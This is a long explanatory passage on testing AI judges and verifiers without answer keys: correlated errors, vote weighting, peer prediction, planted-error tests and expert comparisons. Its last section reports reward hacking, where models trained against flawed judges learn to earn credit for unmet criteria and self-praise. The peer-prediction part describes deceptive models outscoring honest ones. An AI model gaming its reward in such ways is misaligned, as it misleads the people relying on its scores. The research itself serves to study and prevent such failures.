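With the traps included, a unanimous verdict is slightly less reliable than a two-to-one verdict, which is right 88.9% of the time. A split vote rules out a trap, so a developer who sends only split verdicts to a human expert would miss every trap.

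### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The example took the judges' accuracy as given. If errors are independent, a developer can work it out from how often the judges agree. The simplest case is a judge that is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones. Two such judges, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This rearranges to

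2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first judge's accuracy, p₁, is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two judges, without anyone looking up a correct answer. The equations also have a second solution, in which the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the developer has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

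Most judges have different false-pass and false-rejection rates, which doubles the number of error rates to estimate. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that two imperfect medical tests are enough to estimate these rates if doctors use both tests in two populations with different prevalence of the disease. The six unknowns are the two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each population. In each population, the two tests sort people into four groups (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The four shares add up to 1, so each population provides three independent equations, or six in total.

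The same calculation works for two judge models that mark answers from a strong system and a weak one. If a share g of a system's answers is good, the share that both judges pass is

g(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + (1 − g)f₁f₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the judges' false-rejection rates and f₁ and f₂ their false-pass rates. If g were the same for both systems, the second set of equations would only repeat the first. The method also requires each judge to have the same error rates on both sets of answers. That is doubtful here, because a strong system's bad answers may be more persuasive than a weak system's.

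A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene had published a method for larger panels in 1979. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with that guess.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is good, so that reliable judges count for more.
4. Recalculate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures settle.

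All these methods assume that judges' errors are independent once the true quality of an answer is fixed. When the assumption fails, they usually overestimate the judges' accuracy. In the example with traps, any two judges agree on 82.2% of questions, and the formula puts each judge's accuracy at 90% instead of 80%. If the judges share all their errors, it puts their accuracy at 100%. The calculation finds whatever hidden property best explains the pattern of agreement, which may be something other than quality, such as length if every judge on the panel prefers long answers.

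### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from similar data, so their errors are probably not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A judge model that shares a misconception with the model it marks will mark the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

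*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which response is better. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always err together. In the example with traps, the correlation is 0.44.

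A standard formula converts the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure describes how precisely the panel measures an average, not how often a majority vote will be right. Here, though, the majority did little better than a single judge, at 93.3%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety, the average judge agreed with the human label 71% of the time and the majority only 68%.

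Using judges from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. On RewardBench, the average correlation between the errors of leading models from different companies was 0.42, and between those of three of Google's Gemini models it was 0.40. The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, probably because the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim say in their summary that the mixed panel was the most accurate of all, but this is true only for the safety pairs.

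Shared errors also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten small judges significantly preferred one side. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. For the same reason, the 800 ratings of MYCIN and its rivals may make that comparison look more certain than it is.

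Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five provided 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

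The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct labels. The best single judge scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel, and did better than the panel on two other datasets. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, since Kohli needed the labels to identify the best judge. A developer without labels might still prefer a panel to a judge picked at random.

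Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about nine tenths of the questions the majority got wrong, at least one of the other models was right, but voting offers no way to tell which one.

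A panel of models helps when the models make different errors, because votes for wrong answers are then split while votes for the right answer add up. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that this difference in errors determines whether combining models improves accuracy. Asking one model many times mostly repeats its errors. How much its answers agree can still be a good guide to which ones are right, but a panel of different models with the same individual accuracy can choose the right answer more often. All the models still share some errors, and developers have to measure how many for each domain.

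### Weaver and the weighting of weak verifiers

Although shared errors limit what a panel can do, estimating accuracy from agreement can still be useful. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used it to build Weaver, which picks the best of many answers to a question:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, writes 100 answers.
2. A collection of 33 judge models and reward models scores every answer. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least useful verifiers.
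3. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often pairs of verifiers agree. It also needs the overall share of correct answers, which it takes from a labelled sample of 1% of the questions, typically 5 to 10.
4. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct and picks the highest.

Weighting votes by accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and the verifiers err independently. One verifier that is right 90% of the time passes an answer, and two that are right 70% of the time reject it. The first vote favours the answer by 9 to 1, and the other two count against it by (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The combined odds are therefore 9 to 5.4 that the answer is correct.

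Across four benchmarks, Llama's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and its most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a perfect verifier. The handful of labelled questions can't explain this result on their own, because accuracy was about 20% lower when the researchers learned the weights directly from such a small sample than when they used the full answer key.

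Weaver assumes that verifiers make independent errors, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that each extra verifier adds less than the last because verifiers share biases on hard questions. In a recorded talk, MLOps Community's *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Jon Saad-Falcon puts the best number of verifiers at around four to six. The researchers found this by adding verifiers from most to least accurate, using the answer key to rank them.

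These tests are very different from legal or medical practice. The benchmarks contain mathematics problems and exam questions in science and other subjects, all with stored answers. MMLU Pro includes questions on law and health, but each has a single option marked as correct. A hundred letters of advice about the sales manager's clause would not divide cleanly into right and wrong. Some would identify the correct statute but misjudge how the court would rule, and others would do the reverse. Even the 5 to 10 labelled questions would be hard to get, because nobody can label a close case until a court rules.

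Weaver also chooses the best answer available, which may not be good enough. It had trouble on a set of competition problems where few of the 100 answers were correct. If the answers were advice for a patient with chest pain, the developer would need to know whether the chosen one is safe, and ranking first out of a hundred doesn't establish that.

### Rewarding judges for informative reports

Weighting takes each judge's report as given. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant to reward honest reports more than dishonest ones. It scores a judge by how well the judge's report predicts another judge's, so nobody has to know the truth.

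Simply rewarding agreement would not work. If lawyers find a defect in only 10% of contract clauses, a lawyer who wants to agree with a colleague on a doubtful case has a reason to say "no defect" whatever she thinks. One form of peer prediction corrects for this by comparing the colleague's report with what anyone would have expected beforehand:

score = log P(colleague's report, given this report) − log P(colleague's report)

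Suppose that each lawyer reports a defect 10% of the time overall, but that when one finds a defect, the second finds it 60% of the time. If both report it, the first lawyer scores log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. If only she reports it, she scores log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. Her average score for an honest report is 0.75. If she sees the defect but reports none, her average is −0.46, because her colleague will probably report the defect, and her report of none lowered the predicted chance of that.

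*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) sets out two conditions for the 2005 method. The judges must start from the same beliefs about how common each report is, and what one judge sees must be related to what the other sees. Without that relation, a judge who gives the same report every time does at least as well as an honest one. Even when both conditions hold, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. If everyone settles on the same uninformative report, a judge who switches to honesty alone may gain nothing. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) relaxes the first condition by scoring judges over many tasks, but the tasks must be similar, so the approach might suit thousands of routine chest X-rays but probably not unusual contract disputes.

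Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer prediction on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small predictor model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's, and the second model's score is the increase in log probability. This works on whole texts, while consensus methods such as majority voting need matching answers and therefore fail on open-ended tasks, as *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* points out.

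The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so its prediction depends heavily on whether the other model's answer is honest.

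The method was much less reliable outside science. The questions covered 85 subjects, including medicine and law, and the researchers used the stored answers only to check the results. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.66 in science and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere. It was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Deceptive models also outscored honest ones in a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, once they made up half the group. The method was more resistant to this with a smaller predictor.

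Peer prediction may help with judges that lie or don't try, but not with honest judges that share a misconception. If every judge model treats a repealed statute as still in force, their reports will predict each other well and score highly.

### What it means when experts disagree

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each answer has one true quality, so it counts judges who often disagree with the rest as inaccurate. Some of these judges are mistaken, but others know something that the majority doesn't, or prefer a different course that is just as acceptable.

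The MYCIN cases include all of these. For one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis, five of the ten prescriptions were wrong, at least in hindsight, because they contained only drugs that don't work against it or no drugs at all. In six of the ten cases, a smear of the patient's spinal fluid had shown no organism, so everyone had to choose a treatment without knowing the organism, which would have settled many disagreements. Missing context also made physicians in HealthBench more likely to disagree.

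In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight specialists prescribed penicillin. The other four added chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. Penicillin alone would have been effective against the organism. The specialists disagreed about how much protection a patient should have while the cause is still unknown and what risk of side effects to accept for it, so a ninth specialist's vote would not have made either side wrong.

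Developers can often tell these situations apart by asking the experts a further question. An expert who has overlooked a statute will usually change her mind when she sees it. Two experts who assumed different facts should agree once they have the right ones. If they still disagree, the developer can ask whether each would accept the other's answer, as Yu and colleagues did with their category of "acceptable alternative". Many studies skip this step. A third of Kohli's items came from those that most divided the 100 annotators, but only the most common label counted as correct. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings.

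When models agree with each other but not with the answer key, that is also worth investigating. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 exam questions. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Shared training could produce the same pattern, so the agreement is a reason to recheck the key but not enough to correct it.

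Suppose two employment lawyers read the same statute, agree on the facts, and still disagree about whether the sales manager's clause is enforceable. A verifier that must rule the clause enforceable or unenforceable will reject a competent lawyer's view whichever it chooses. It could instead pass advice that describes the disagreement and fail advice that claims certainty either way.

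## How to test a verifier without an answer key

A developer who builds a verifier for legal or medical work usually has to test it without stored answers. Estimating its error rates from agreement between judges works only if the judges' errors are independent, and language models' errors seldom are. But the developer can often get other useful information, for example by putting a known error into a sound answer or asking experts to mark a small sample.

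| Test | What the developer must already know | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors and sound controls | That the original is sound and the change makes it wrong | Whether the verifier catches errors nobody thought of planting |
| Pairs with a known order | Which of two outputs is better | Whether the better one is good enough |
| Irrelevant changes | That a change should not affect the verdict | Whether the verdict was right to begin with |
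| Comparison with experts | That the experts are right about the sample | Errors that the experts and the verifier share |
| Later outcomes | What happened afterwards | Cases whose outcome nobody observes |

### Planted errors and known-good controls

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a version of the first test for chemistry teaching. It starts with a lab report that a chemist has checked by hand, in which a student makes adipic acid from 2.75 mL of cyclohexene with a yield of about 55.5%. Lavinda wrote five altered copies, each with a different error. One reported more product than the reaction could make, and another gave the starting volume as 2.75 litres. A good verifier should accept the original and object to the copies.

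Each report went to the free version of ChatGPT in a new conversation. The first message asked for an ordinary evaluation, the second said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and the third asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors after the first message and all five after each of the other two. At first it accepted the 2.75 litres, identified a different ingredient as the one that ran out first, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. After the second message it identified the unit error but kept the 51.2%, which shows that a verifier can find an error without repairing it.

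After the second message told ChatGPT that something was wrong, it kept its correct calculation for the sound report but began to raise speculative doubts, and later called the melting point "almost too good". Without this control, the second message would look like a pure improvement. The experiment is too small to measure error rates, since it has one control and one run per report, and some copies contained more than one change. Even a verifier that missed 45% of such errors would catch five out of five about one time in 20.

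In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied the method on a larger scale to AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in correct runs, such as a tenfold change in a dose, an order for the wrong patient, or a missing laboratory test. Six open models judged each faulty run and, separately, the correct run it came from. The main measure is J, which here is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of correct runs it flags.

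| What the judge saw | J, final answer unchanged by the error | J, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the hospital system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 79% of the 12 most dangerous errors, but their warnings had nothing to do with the errors. None of the errors changed the final answer, so the judges read exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. Adding the agent's reasoning made judges worse at spotting misreported clinical values, perhaps because the reasoning made a false value seem more credible.

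The planted errors also exposed a weakness in the benchmark's official grader, which passed all 38 runs with a missing laboratory test. Ghafouri reports that the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record together caught 97% of the planted errors. That figure probably overstates how well the combination works, because the checker's rules cover much the same mistakes that Ghafouri planted.

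The same method can test a rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model that had not seen the criteria to plant 13 types of medical error in answers to HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Rubrics often gave the faulty answer the same score as the original, and in one example a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score. The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the specific fact that had changed. In a preliminary experiment with errors that were hard to detect, removing such criteria increased the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

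Farrow and colleagues could improve detection by adding criteria for the planted types of error, but somebody had to name those types in advance. Planted errors have the same limitation in law. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) produced more than 7,500 contracts with planted discrepancies in ten categories, and found that models often missed the subtle ones. A verifier that caught all ten categories might still miss other kinds of error.

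### Known order and irrelevant changes

Comparing two outputs requires less knowledge than judging either one alone. A letter to the sales manager that omits a filing deadline is worse than the same letter with it, even if nobody knows whether a court will enforce the clause, so the verifier should rate it lower. A developer can also make a change that shouldn't matter, such as giving the manager a different surname, and test whether the verdict stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which checks whether a result responds to a change as it should when nobody knows what the correct result is.

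How a verifier should respond to a change in the text depends on what it measures, so a fixed list of "harmless" changes is unsafe. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In law, replacing one state's name with another changes only a word or two but may reverse the answer.

SANE has Claude Opus 5 read a judge's instructions and devise suitable changes to a text. For a judge of toxicity, it took a neutral paragraph about a neighbourhood programme and added a sentence comparing a residents' association to "a daycare room", which should not lower the toxicity score. Across five judges, which scored qualities such as fluency and professionalism, SANE produced 77 usable groups of tests, and 31 of them exposed at least one fault.

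Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 models by how many tests they passed when judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. They compared this ranking with one based on human labels, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for an older tool with a fixed list of changes. This is good evidence that SANE's tests measure how well models judge faithfulness, but faithfulness is only one of the five qualities.

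A judge that gave every text the same score would pass the toxicity test above and every test with an irrelevant change. Developers therefore also need tests in which the score has to change. Even if a judge ranks texts in the correct order, the ranking doesn't show where to set the pass mark.

### Experts and later outcomes

Experts can mark a sample to show how much agreement to require of a verifier. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this before using a model to grade answers to 413 questions about American law. Three attorneys and three candidate AI judges marked 341 criteria from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria, while the attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. The paper concludes that all three AI judges exceeded the human baseline.

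That comparison is unfair to the attorneys, because it compares a judge's agreement with the majority to one attorney's agreement with another. If any two of three people agree 83.4% of the time, all three agree on about 75% of the criteria, and each sides with the majority about 92% of the time. But the 92% is too high for a fair comparison, because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority. GPT-5.4's average agreement with a single attorney must lie between about 79% and 87.5%, so it may be slightly better or slightly worse than an attorney.

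Drozdov and colleagues report false positives and false negatives as shares of all criteria (5.6% and 7.0%), so these rates also need converting. The attorneys failed 32.3% of the criteria. GPT-5.4 therefore passed about 17% of the criteria the attorneys failed and rejected about 10% of those they passed.

Experts agree more closely in some fields. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers judged whether spreadsheets and presentations met 2,464 criteria, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer then settled their disagreements. Many of the criteria concern a figure or a label in a file, which probably explains the high agreement. Because 66.3% of the criteria were met, Dücker and colleagues score verifiers by how well they identify the unmet ones.

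Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that experts and models share, but only if the developer follows up both the passes and the rejections. Suppose a hospital's verifier approves advice to stay at home for 1,000 patients, and three of them had heart attacks, so 0.3% of the approvals were wrong. If 27 of the 200 patients whose advice it rejected also had heart attacks, it approved 3 of the 30 dangerous pieces of advice, a false-pass rate of 10%. The hospital can't calculate that rate from the approvals alone. This is harder for a law firm, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time there are enough court rulings.

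### LangChain's study of legal verifiers

Expert marking is expensive, so developers are tempted to let a strong model provide the reference answers. Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, a study of how cheaply a model could grade legal work. The study was by LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring AI agents, and Harvey, a legal AI company. An agent running the model Kimi K2.6 completed 40 tasks from Harvey's public benchmark, in mergers, tax, start-up financing, and trusts and estates. The tasks had 2,348 criteria in total, and an output had to meet all the criteria for its task to pass.

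The reference labels are verdicts from Claude Opus 4.7, which marked one criterion at a time. A "false pass" in the study is a criterion that another model passed and Opus failed. If Opus was wrong about a criterion, a verifier that judged it correctly would be marked wrong.

GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict as Opus on 95.7% of the criteria. Trivedy and colleagues suggest that some criteria are too vague to mark consistently and that 95.7% may be a reasonable upper limit. Mistakes by either model may also explain part of the gap. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since leading models often make the same mistakes. Small differences add up under this grading rule because a task has 59 criteria on average. If the disagreements fell at random, the two models would differ on at least one criterion in about 92% of tasks.

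The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 had a false-pass rate of 48.4% when it marked one criterion at a time and 34.7% when it marked a task's whole list in a batch. When marking one at a time, Haiku would miss the failure about half the time if an output fails exactly one criterion. If the output fails five, and Haiku's mistakes are independent, it would miss all of them less than 3% of the time. So Haiku is most likely to approve work that is nearly right, where a busy lawyer is also least likely to notice the problem.

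Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had false-pass rates of 10.7% when checking one at a time and 15.6% when checking in batch. A stricter prompt lowered these to 9.5% and 14.2%, but the team developed that prompt by studying DeepSeek's disagreements with Opus in the same experiment. The post also doesn't report the false-rejection rates under the stricter prompt, which matter because a verifier can always reduce false passes by rejecting more. The study is useful evidence that DeepSeek can imitate Opus at a small fraction of the cost, but it didn't test how closely Opus's judgments match a lawyer's.

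### What each mistake costs

Trivedy and colleagues pay most attention to false passes because a person can review whatever the verifier rejects. This is usually right in contract review. Suppose each clause the verifier wrongly rejects takes $50 of a lawyer's time, and each one it wrongly passes costs the client $2,000 on average. If the probability of a defect is p, the expected cost is $2,000p for passing the clause and $50(1 − p) for rejecting it. Rejection costs less whenever p is above 50/2,050, or about 2.4%, so the verifier should send a clause to the lawyer even when it is probably fine.

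The best judge can depend on how harmful each kind of error is. For every 1,000 criteria in Drozdov and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.4 made 56 false passes and 70 false rejections, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made 29 false passes and 97 false rejections. Both made 126 errors in total, so a law firm should prefer Gemini if a false pass is even slightly worse for it than a false rejection.

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced, which matters when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly marks 10% of met criteria as unmet, at random, it will reject about 60% of perfect answers to a question with nine criteria. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its overall verdict matched the attorneys' on 39 of the 45 answers, so its mistakes must have clustered in a few answers.

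Developers testing a triage verifier should measure separately how often it passes wrong advice to stay at home and how often it passes needless advice to go to hospital. Farrow and colleagues' list of medical errors includes both, but a single false-pass rate hides the large difference in harm between them. A patient wrongly told to stay at home may die, and nobody is due to look at the case again, while a patient sent to hospital needlessly loses an afternoon.

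False rejections are also different in triage because each one does more harm as their number grows. A lawyer who receives too many flagged clauses can work late or postpone the signing. If a triage verifier rejects sound advice to stay at home and sends those patients to hospital, the first few add little to the queue, but hundreds would delay treatment for people having heart attacks. No fixed weighting of the two errors will therefore be right for both a quiet night and a crowded one.

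### The No-Data Algorithm

De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, claims to establish trust in a judge without any labelled answers. The method borrows from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another that it knows something by answering random challenges. De Wynter assumes that the correct label for an output x has the form

f(x) = σ(C(x))

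Here C(x) is the list of yes-or-no answers to a set of criteria, and σ is the rule that combines them into a label, such as "pass only if every answer is yes". An examiner, which may be a program or another model, tests the judge. Both know the criteria, and the judge claims to know the right label as well. For each output, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The judge gives a label and produces a second output that should be similar to the first in every way that matters to the criteria.
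2. The examiner chooses one of two challenges at random. One tests whether the parts of the two outputs meet the same individual criteria. The other tests whether the two complete lists of answers are identical.
3. If the judge fails, the procedure records a failure and may reverse the label, with a probability set in advance. If it passes, another round begins, up to a fixed number.

The measure of trust is the share of outputs on which the judge passes every round. De Wynter argues that a judge that doesn't know the labels can prepare for one challenge but not both. According to the proof, such a judge passes each round with probability 1/4, so it passes all r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or 1 in 64 for three rounds.

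The number looks too favourable, because a judge that has prepared for only one of two equally likely challenges should pass half the time, or 1 in 8 times over three rounds. A more serious problem is that neither challenge tests the label. Suppose the criteria for the sales manager's clause are whether it lasts a year or less, whether it covers only his territory, and whether the employer has a legitimate interest to protect. A judge could write a second clause with the same three answers and pass every challenge, whether it had called the first clause enforceable or unenforceable.

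In one of De Wynter's own experiments with strings of zeros and ones, a simple decision tree passed every challenge although only 62.2% of its labels were correct.

The method did better at detecting judges that couldn't apply the criteria. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 acted as both judge and examiner for chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. Under the intended rubric, it passed the challenges on about 87% of answers, and 76% of its labels matched those of native speakers. Under an almost unrelated rubric, it passed on about 1%, and its labels were no better than chance. However, De Wynter had first used labelled answers to choose the prompts.

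De Wynter says that the assumption about labels "is not a strong assumption" because every label must have a reason. The assumption holds where a written rule determines the verdict, such as a policy that lists the forms a complete file must contain. It fails for the chest pain question if the label is whether the patient is having a heart attack. Two patients can have the same answer to every criterion when only one of them is having a heart attack, and then no rule for combining the answers can label both correctly.

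For the clause, lawyers could list the factors that courts consider, but a court may weigh them differently or add a new one. The examiner would also have to decide whether the employer's interest is legitimate, which may be what the lawyers disagree about. De Wynter accepts that if users supply a substitute rubric, the guarantee covers only that rubric. The algorithm can therefore detect when a judge misapplies agreed criteria, but it can't show that the judge's legal or clinical conclusions are right.

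### Checking the checker

The examiner in the No-Data Algorithm needs testing too, as does whatever supplies the trusted judgement in the other tests. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 clinical reviewers whether a sample of the planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers answered yes in about 80% of reviews, but the two reviewers of each pair agreed on only 69.2% of the 117 pairs. Some errors counted as missed in such a test may therefore not matter. Ludwick and Hsiao used the majority of three GPT-5.2 verdicts to decide whether SANE's tests were valid, so those tests rest on one model's judgement.

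Adding another model to judge the judge doesn't solve the problem, because that model needs testing too. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this approach and finds it promising, but lists biases shared between models as an unsolved problem. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may miss errors in GPT-written clinical text. If it does, a third GPT model checking the judge would probably miss them as well.

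The regress matters less when the trusted judgement is much easier than the one being tested. Ghafouri had to know only that a required laboratory test was missing from a run, which anyone can confirm by reading the record. The LangChain study is weaker because its trusted judgement, a model's reading of complex legal work, is as hard as the task it was meant to test. For the sales manager's clause, a developer can insert a repealed statute into a sound letter and see whether the verifier flags it. This method doesn't work for the conclusion that one year is reasonable, because the developer would first have to know which conclusion is wrong.

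## What happens when a system is trained against the check

Planted errors and expert samples show how a verifier performs on existing answers. If a developer then trains a system on the verifier's scores, the system's answers shift toward whatever scores highly, including answers that the verifier scores highly by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. The term doesn't imply intent to cheat.

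### Why training magnifies a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge model overrates answers that praise themselves, and one ordinary answer in a hundred does this. If a developer uses the judge only to compare two systems, the mistake hardly changes either system's average score. In training, the model being trained might write 16 answers to a question, of which one praises itself and scores 0.6 while the other fifteen score 0.5. The formula from DeepSeek-R1 divides by the spread of the group's scores, so the self-praising answer gets a weight of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. The weights would be the same if the self-praising answer had scored only 0.51. Training makes such answers more common, so the mistake can grow from affecting 1% of the scores to affecting most of them.

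Random mistakes only weaken the training signal, but an error that depends on a feature the model can produce pushes training towards that feature.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created errors of this kind on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a judge that added a 0.5 bonus to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and they also recorded each score without the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off. Training on HealthBench conversations without any bonus raised the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The two scores diverged sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, possibly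 because training on good answers also spread the feature. A developer would find this hard to notice because the feature at first looks like part of the improvement.

In practice, nobody knows a judge's mistakes in advance, and the rubric can also be faulty. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the judge credits criteria that the answer didn't meet. In the second, the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something important, so the score can rise while the answers get worse.

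### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one copy of the model learned from marks given by GPT-4o mini and another from marks given by a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers but did not influence training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

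| | Trained on GPT-4o mini's marks | Trained on GPT-OSS-120B's marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's agreement with the reference judges before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credit that all three reference judges rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that all three reference judges rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
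| HealthBench score at the start, peak and end (medical models) | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

The model trained on GPT-4o mini's marks improved at first. Its medical score from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 while its score from GPT-4o mini kept rising. By the end, most of the new credit from GPT-4o mini was for criteria that no reference judge thought the answers met. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the reference judges, but the share of their credit that the reference judges rejected rose by about the same amount.

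A standard accuracy test would have given little warning of this. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, GPT-4o mini reached a macro F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.2. A developer who saw only those figures might reasonably have chosen the cheaper judge. The reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same test, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the 15% to 21% of new credit that they rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's case may reflect their own mistakes.

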